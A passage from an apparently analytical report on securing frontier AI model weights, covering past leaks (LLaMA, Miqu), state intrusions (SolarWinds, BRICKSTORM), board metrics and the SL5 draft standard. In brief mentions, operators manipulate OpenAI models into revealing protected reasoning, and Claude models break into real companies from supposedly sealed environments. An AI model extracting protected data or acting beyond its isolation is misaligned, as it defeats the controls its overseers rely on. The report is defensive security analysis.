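Monitoring Meta's network would have helped little, because a download by an approved researcher looks the same whether or not they plan to share the files. The leak became known through the public post. Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, of a kind meant for tracing leaks, but that Meta took no visible action in the first few days.

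Meta later sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. By then, 4chan users claimed to be running the model on their own machines. In June, Hawley and a fellow senator asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of the release and what it had done to prevent abuse. In July, the company released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### Miqu, January 2024

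In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reports that in most early tests Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the best open model from the French company Mistral. On one test, only GPT-4 did better. Users began to suspect that Miqu was also a Mistral model.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak about three days after the upload. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. The company had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with "a few selected customers", and had distributed the result "quite openly".

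The leaked copy was quantised, or compressed by storing each weight less precisely. The largest version took up under 50 gigabytes, compared with about 140 at two bytes per weight. The leaked model also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a copy. Mensch did not say whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer.

Mistral could have kept a list of which customers held the model and when each stopped needing it. Mistral had finished the main training in September 2023, so a customer could have held a copy for about four months. It is not publicly known how long the employee had the file before posting it.

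Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral and did not demand that the files be removed. Mistral could respond mildly because it already had better models. A developer whose best current model leaked would stand to lose much more, with the same few options for responding.

### Other leaks, and the absence of a confirmed closed-model theft

Two other leaks came shortly before an official release. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* records that Stable Diffusion, an image model, reportedly leaked before its release in August 2022. In July 2024, a torrent of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model appeared about a day before Meta published it. The developers lost some control over timing, but the weights were about to become public anyway.

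As of early December 2026, there is no known public confirmation that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Some reported incidents sound similar but did not involve stolen weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated the company's models into revealing protected reasoning, the internal record a model makes as it works through a task. This was distillation and did not involve compromising a database. The contractors in Anthropic's vendor-key incident could query Mythos Preview but never had its weights, and Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li stand accused or convicted of taking other secrets.

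The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, since a theft could go unnoticed or undisclosed.

### Thefts and exposures of related secrets

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker had taken details from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

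OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the person had no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of it more than a year later.

A count of people with access to the weights would not have included access to the forum. But staff conversations can reveal where the weights are, who looks after them and which controls people find easy to avoid. A developer could count the accounts that can read its most sensitive technical discussions and remove those that nobody needs.

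Anthropic exposed internal material twice in March 2026. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left documents in an unsecured data store. Later that month, a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (OECD, 2026). The source code doesn't include the model's weights, because Claude Code runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to a model on a server.

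*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats these lapses and the vendor-key incident as signs of a low baseline of security. That may be right, but publishing a website or software package is different work from securing a training cluster, and different teams may do it. The essay also rates frontier companies at roughly SL3 but gives no measurement to support the rating.

Intrusions into code repositories are the near cases more relevant to a loss like NovelAI's. The music-generation company Suno found in November 2025 that an intruder had reached its source code, most of it out of date. The public learned of the intrusion only from news reports in July 2026, and the company confirmed it, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hacktron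 AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing in September 2026. Developers who keep weights, or passwords that lead to them, in code repositories should include those repositories when they map routes to the weights.

### The cases against the candidate indicators

The table compares five cases with the measurements a board might receive. The entries are inferences from public accounts, since none of the companies has published its internal figures from the time. "Green" means the measurement would have given no warning.

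| Case | Would probably have moved | Would have stayed green | Would have helped, but there is no public sign that it existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | Unregistered weight copies, if the repositories held any | Outside copies; alarms for very large transfers | A test of how far a stolen repository login leads |
| LLaMA | Outside recipients, within days | Unpatched flaws; insider flags on Meta's staff; alarms for outgoing data | A limit on recipients, set before the release |
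| Miqu | Outside recipients, with each new customer | The same three, at Mistral | Proof that customers had deleted old copies |
| OpenAI forum | None clearly | People who can reach the weights; weight copies | A count of accounts that can read sensitive discussions |
| Claude Code | None | Every measurement of weight security | A check of each package's contents before release |

Meta and Mistral could have had perfect scores on most of the measurements in this table and still lost their weights, because patching, monitoring and vetting protect the developer's own systems but not the recipients'. The number of recipients would have risen before the loss in both cases. But it would have risen just as much if no one had leaked the weights, so two cases cannot show how well it predicts a leak.

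### Did outside copies matter more than hacking skill?

Outsiders who already hold the files can leak them without any hacking skill. The three main cases do not establish that copies held by outsiders are a greater danger in general than intrusion, because even if leaks were equally likely to come from recipients and from intruders, at least two out of three would come from recipients half the time.

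A fair comparison would also need to include the models that did not leak. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose developers had privately shared 20 models and two leaked, while they kept 100 in-house and one leaked. The leak rates would be 10% and 1%, so sharing would look ten times as dangerous. If spies had also secretly stolen nine of the models kept in-house, both rates would be 10%.

All three main leaks came to light when someone posted the files or links to them, so thefts that were kept secret are missing from the record. The known cases therefore over-represent enthusiasts and under-represent professional thieves. Enthusiasts want others to use the weights and often get their copies from a friend or an employer.

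Developers are more willing to share weights they value less, and Meta and Mistral both shared theirs deliberately. Anthropic and OpenAI guard their best models much more closely. The LLaMA and Miqu cases provide almost no evidence about intruders or a developer's own staff, which are the remaining risks for a developer that gives no copies to outsiders.

The case for counting outside copies depends more on how leaks happen than on how many there have been. Each recipient exposes the weights to people the developer did not hire and machines it may not be able to monitor. The same reasoning applies to permission to use a model. After the vendor-key incident, a security chief told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at about 40 companies had probably had access to Mythos Preview, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

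### Counting copies outside the developer's control

An outside copy is one that the developer cannot reliably monitor or withdraw. A practical test is to count a copy as outside the developer's control unless the developer meets all three of these conditions:

- it alone holds the keys that decrypt the file;
- it receives the access logs automatically;
- it can delete or disable the copy without the host's help.

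A copy in a cloud provider's data centre might pass, although the provider's staff still have physical access to the machine. The report should list such copies on a separate line so that readers can see them. If the developer does not know whether a copy passes, it should count the copy as outside.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Outside weight copies |
| Definition | Copies of all or part of a protected model's weights that fail the control test, including compressed, fine-tuned and retired versions |
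| Unit | Number of copies, with the number of recipient organisations and of people there who can copy the files |
| Data source | Approvals and delivery records, checked each month against a signed list from every recipient |
| Owner | The head of security, by name |
| Amber threshold | Any request for a new outside copy, before anyone sends it |
| Red threshold | Any copy without the board's approval; any copy still in place after its agreed end date; any recipient who cannot list the people with access; any copy found in public |
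| Who is told | Amber: the chief executive, before delivery. Red: the chair of the board's risk committee, within 24 hours |

The amber threshold is set at the request because of the LLaMA leak. A monthly count on 31 January would have shown no recipients, and the count on 31 March would have come four weeks after the leak. The most useful time to intervene is therefore before delivery.

The red threshold allows approved copies but no unapproved ones, because one unapproved copy is enough for a permanent loss. A government customer, for example, may have a good reason to run a model on its own premises, and the board can approve that if it knows how many people are involved. This is a policy choice, because there have been too few leaks to show how many approved copies are safe.

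Suppose a developer has given two copies to each of three government sites, where 90 people can copy the files, and one copy to a testing company for a project that ended in June. In September, four organisations hold seven copies, the same as in May, but the indicator is red because the testing company still has a copy it no longer needs. The leak of Mistral's old model shows the risk of leaving such copies in place.

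The count is a minimum, because recipients can make copies without telling the developer. Watermarking each recipient's version differently would help trace a leak and might deter one, but someone would still have to find the leaked file. Independent auditors could visit recipients to check whether their lists are complete.

Managers could also lower the count while increasing the risk. If they replaced five recipients that each gave 20 people access with one that gave 2,000 people access, the number of organisations would fall by 80% but the number of people with access would rise twentyfold. A better way to reduce the count is to let recipients use the model on the developer's servers.

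## Case reports of state intrusions and what routine metrics showed

Even a developer that keeps every copy of its weights on its own servers has to stop intruders, the most capable of whom work for governments. No theft of a leading model has been confirmed, so the closest evidence comes from investigations of how state hackers got into other companies with large security budgets. Most of those companies' internal security reports are secret, so what their routine metrics showed at the time must be inferred from the investigators' findings.

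### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

Russia's foreign intelligence service had access to SolarWinds' network by September 2019. It installed a program on the servers that turn source code into finished software. Whenever engineers built a new version of Orion, a tool for managing networks, the program replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor (a hidden way in), then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result with its own certificate and began shipping it in March 2020.

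Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected version of Orion, but the hackers went deeper into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, which left less activity to notice. The backdoor also waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators and disguised its messages as Orion traffic.

For Orion's customers, patching figures were misleading. A customer that installed every update within a day had an excellent record but got the backdoor early, while one that was a year behind escaped it. Access figures would have looked normal, because the hackers used the wide rights Orion already had over the networks it managed. No company's detection figures included the intrusion until someone found it months later.

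The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, after the hackers stole its testing tools. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and they traced the intrusion back to Orion. WIRED later reported that the Justice Department had seen odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and called in outside investigators, who could not find the cause. A detection-time metric that stopped at the first alert would have recorded a successful detection in May, half a year before anyone understood what had happened.

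### The stolen Microsoft signing key, 2023

In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They had obtained a signing key, a secret number Microsoft uses to approve the digital passes that give access to its email service. With it they could issue their own passes and get in without a password or a second proof of identity. The key was meant for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open organisations' accounts.

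A victim could have required hardware keys for every login and still had its email stolen. It had no patch to install, because the flaw was in Microsoft's service. Its list of people with access to each mailbox could also have been accurate, because an attacker who forges a login token doesn't appear on such a list. An AI developer faces the same danger if a single signing key lets its holder pose as any person or machine authorised to read the weights.

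The State Department found the intrusion in June 2023, about a month after the first known break-in, through an alert its analysts had written. The alert relied on detailed mailbox logs that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive subscription. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, could not establish how the hackers got the key. If they took it during an earlier intrusion in 2021, as Microsoft suspected, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

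### BRICKSTORM and F5, 2025

In September 2025, Google described a campaign by hackers it linked to China, who broke into law firms, software providers and other technology companies and used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. The intrusions lasted 393 days on average. Google's Mandiant staff had spent months responding to separate break-ins before the campaign was described. The hackers exploited a zero-day in at least one case, but in many others investigators could not determine how they got in because the victims no longer had the logs.

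Besides hiding on equipment that cannot run detection software, the intruders copied whole virtual machines, including servers that hold a network's passwords. They opened the copies without switching them on, so any security software installed on them never ran. If a company has 5,000 computers with detection software and 60 network appliances that cannot run it, the security team could accurately report 100% coverage of supported machines. Coverage of all machines would be 98.8%, and an intruder hiding on an appliance would be in the uncovered 1.2%.

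F5, whose equipment directs and protects traffic on corporate networks, found state-backed hackers in its systems in August 2025. F5 did not explain in its disclosure how it noticed them. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had entered in late 2023 and that F5 had sent customers a guide to hunting for the BRICKSTORM malware, although the company did not publicly name the intruder.

When F5 disclosed the theft in October, it released fixes for 44 flaws, including some whose details the hackers had taken. Until then, a customer could have installed every available F5 patch and still been vulnerable through flaws that a foreign government knew about.

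### The argument that good figures mean little

Routine metrics cover the attack routes a company already monitors, and a state has the resources to look for others. The routes RAND lists include direct access to zero-days at scale, vendors that hold sensitive information, signals that leak from hardware, and job candidates placed by a spy agency. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced state methods. Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials.

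An attacker who learns what a company measures can also choose a route its metrics don't cover. If a developer patches its servers within three days but never examines its suppliers' code, a state that learns this will go through a supplier, and the patching figure won't reflect the attack. States have reason to make the effort. Constantin reports that the head of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, says Big Tech is now a target in the same way as countries are.

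The three cases repeatedly involve suppliers and unknown flaws, but none is known to have involved tampered hardware or a recruited employee. Concern about those last two routes therefore rests mainly on expert judgement and other cases. These routes may also leave investigators the least evidence.

### The reply that bad figures still count

Investigators and journalists also described ordinary failings in each case, and simple figures could have exposed most of them.

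| Intrusion | Ordinary failing | Figure that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | According to the SEC's complaint, hackers used stolen credentials to log in remotely from a device the company did not manage | Unmanaged devices that can connect |
| Microsoft | The signing key was due for retirement in March 2021 and still worked in May 2023 | Active keys past their retirement date |
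| BRICKSTORM victims | They did not monitor some network equipment, and deleted logs too soon | Share of all devices with working logs, and how long the logs last |
| F5 | According to Bloomberg, staff left F5's own product exposed to the internet, against the advice F5 gives customers | Exposed services that break the company's rules |

Microsoft's case is the clearest. The company had been replacing these keys by hand, stopped after an outage in 2021, and had no alert for keys that were too old. The review board called the intrusion preventable. The SolarWinds entry is weaker evidence because the SEC's allegations never went to trial, although the complaint quoted an engineer's 2018 warning about the same weakness.

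A basic control also stopped the SolarWinds backdoor at some organisations. CISA told a US senator in 2021 that customers whose firewalls blocked all outgoing connections from their Orion servers suffered no further intrusion. The backdoor could not contact its operators, even though those customers did not know it was there. Blocking outgoing traffic by default can therefore work against a capable state, provided that no exception covers the compromised machine.

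Hindsight makes these failings look more predictive than they are. Most large companies probably have a key overdue for rotation or an unmanaged device, and nobody has counted the ones that state hackers tried and failed to break into. Tracking these failings is still useful to a board because they cost little to find and fix.

Both sides of the dispute can be right, because good and bad figures carry different weight. Suppose one developer in ten could withstand a top state operation. Suppose also that every routine figure is green at 95% of those developers and at 60% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show how the evidence works:

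- If a developer's figures are all green, the chance that it could withstand the operation rises from 10% to about 15%.
- If any figure is red, the chance falls to about 1.4%.

A board should treat a red figure as a serious warning about state attackers and a green one as almost no reassurance.

### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

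Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their systems, was harsher, saying neither fully meets SL3. Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response to the SolarWinds hack, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". The disagreement over SL3 matters for defending against insiders and criminals, but it changes little for state attackers, because stopping even a state's standard operations takes SL4.

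Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the rating's precision, because an outsider can read policies and interview staff but cannot count the accounts that bypass two-person approval or check whether a limit on outgoing data works. The rating could be too harsh if RAND missed controls that Anthropic keeps secret, or too generous if it accepted controls that have many exceptions. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by letting its embedded evaluators repeat the assessment with access to the logs.

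The objection has less force on the main point, which Anthropic had already conceded. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company had put state attackers who combine several new zero-days out of scope, and had said that no frontier developer could yet defend against them. That claim about competitors is hard to check, since Anthropic presumably knows its own defences far better than theirs, but it fits the placing that the Financial Times reported for OpenAI.

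thezvi criticised Anthropic for leaving state attackers out of scope when it has a model, for internal use only, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The criticism identifies a gap in how companies report risk. A control can be green because it works against every attacker in scope, while the model it protects has become valuable enough to attract the attackers who are out of scope. A board report should therefore list the excluded attackers on a line of their own, marked "not defended", next to the models they would most want.

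The incentive to steal from these companies also grew that week. The NSA had warned on 2 December, as Faisal notes, that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. A spy who reached a developer's network might now look for such research as well as weights.

### What the SL5 draft standard requires

If routine metrics cannot show that a developer would withstand a top state operation, a board needs other evidence. The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 describes how a developer should build its network, buildings and workforce so that some thefts become impractical even if monitoring fails. A board can ask whether each of these measures is in place, although Thiergart and colleagues do not present the standard as a replacement for metrics.

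The draft adapts 43 controls in ten families from the US government's main catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and many others would also be needed. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Its central idea is the weight enclave, a small isolated network in one building that holds the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. The enclave sits inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in the enclave, and must test and sign each program before running it there. AI agents can run experiments more freely in confined areas of the larger network, away from the weights.

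Rooms that give access to this network have no windows where safety rules allow, no wireless devices, and double doors that admit one person at a time. Two approved people must be present whenever the room is in use, and everyone else needs an escort. "Clearance" here means company approval. The draft divides staff into five levels, with referee interviews at the top two and repeat checks every 13 to 18 months.

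AI chips would have to block their host computer from accessing their memory, so that an intruder who controls the computer still cannot read the weights. They would also have to prove which software they are running. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and chip makers' commercial security claims exclude physical attacks.

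The table gives a possible check for each main requirement and a way in which it could still fail.

| Structural fact | How an independent team could check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network that holds weights has no outside connection | Trace the cables, then try to send out a test file | Someone carries out a drive |
| Hardware limits the data leaving the enclave | Push random data through and time it | A thief compresses the weights more than the company expected |
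| Only tested, signed code runs near the weights | Submit an unsigned program | Someone inserts a backdoor before signing, as at SolarWinds |
| Two approved people are present in every secure room | Compare door records with the approved list | A spy passes the company's checks |
| Chips keep their memory closed to the host computer | Test a sample from each delivery | Someone tampers with chips outside the sample |

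These facts are harder to manipulate than a count of alerts and do not depend on knowing the attacker's method, but they can stop being true. The supposedly sealed environments in which Claude models broke into real companies had an internet connection that nobody had noticed, so a diagram of an isolated network is weak evidence without a test. The draft calls for regular exfiltration tests, continuous monitoring of staff and action when warning signs appear. Routine metrics would still be useful for showing whether the structure is intact.

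Some of the protections may be too weak even if a developer implements all of them. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough to exclude a state's recruits, and suggest that government help may be necessary. They also leave open whether encrypted links between distant sites can resist such attackers. The recent discoveries about cryptography make that question more urgent. The company's own security chief would certify that the buildings comply, and the draft lists how much assurance this gives as an open question.

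### The cost in money and research speed

Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the government own them. Existing sites may be hard to convert. Researchers whose study circulated in the White House told TIME, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate, were probably vulnerable to model theft. A developer that waits for a theft before changing its building plans could be left with data centres it cannot secure.

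The larger objection is that these measures would slow research. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's acknowledgement that isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access could delay the development of models. The effect of limiting outgoing data could be severe, though the draft lets each organisation set its own limit. BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted more than a year on average, so a developer might want a half-terabyte compressed copy of its model to take two years to transfer out. That would require a limit of about 63 kilobits a second, which at four bytes per token is enough for only about 40 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second.

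Compressing the text would raise that number severalfold, and the draft suggests other ways to send less data. The enclave could remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, or send out only summaries of results. The best model could also write a plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. Each method somewhat limits what researchers can see or do.

Training one model across several sites would be harder still, because the sites have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights. A full set of corrections for two trillion weights, at two bytes each, would total four terabytes and take about 16 years to transfer under the same limit. Under the draft, staff would have to use encrypted drives to carry anything that exceeds the limit. The draft mentions a daily exchange by drive as a speculative option and acknowledges that training across distant sites may be infeasible.

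An SL5 network could not serve the public either, since the draft bans public access to any part of it. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access. Under the ban, a company that still depends on customers would lose most of the model's revenue unless it also ran a copy on a less secure network, where a thief could steal it.

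Nevo answers these objections by proposing to build the tools and facilities now and decide later when to use them. This would preserve the option of SL5 without slowing today's research, and pilot sites that run models but do not train them would be cheaper than full-scale ones. The plan would not protect models that developers have already trained. Nevo also expects market incentives to fall short, because a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage, while much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. This supports a common legal requirement, which Neuberger also favours.

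Under the draft, each developer decides which of its models need SL5 protection, so a company could claim to comply while leaving its best model off the list for as long as protecting it would be inconvenient. The board should set the capability threshold before training begins, and require a written reason and a review date whenever a model passes the threshold but remains outside an enclave.
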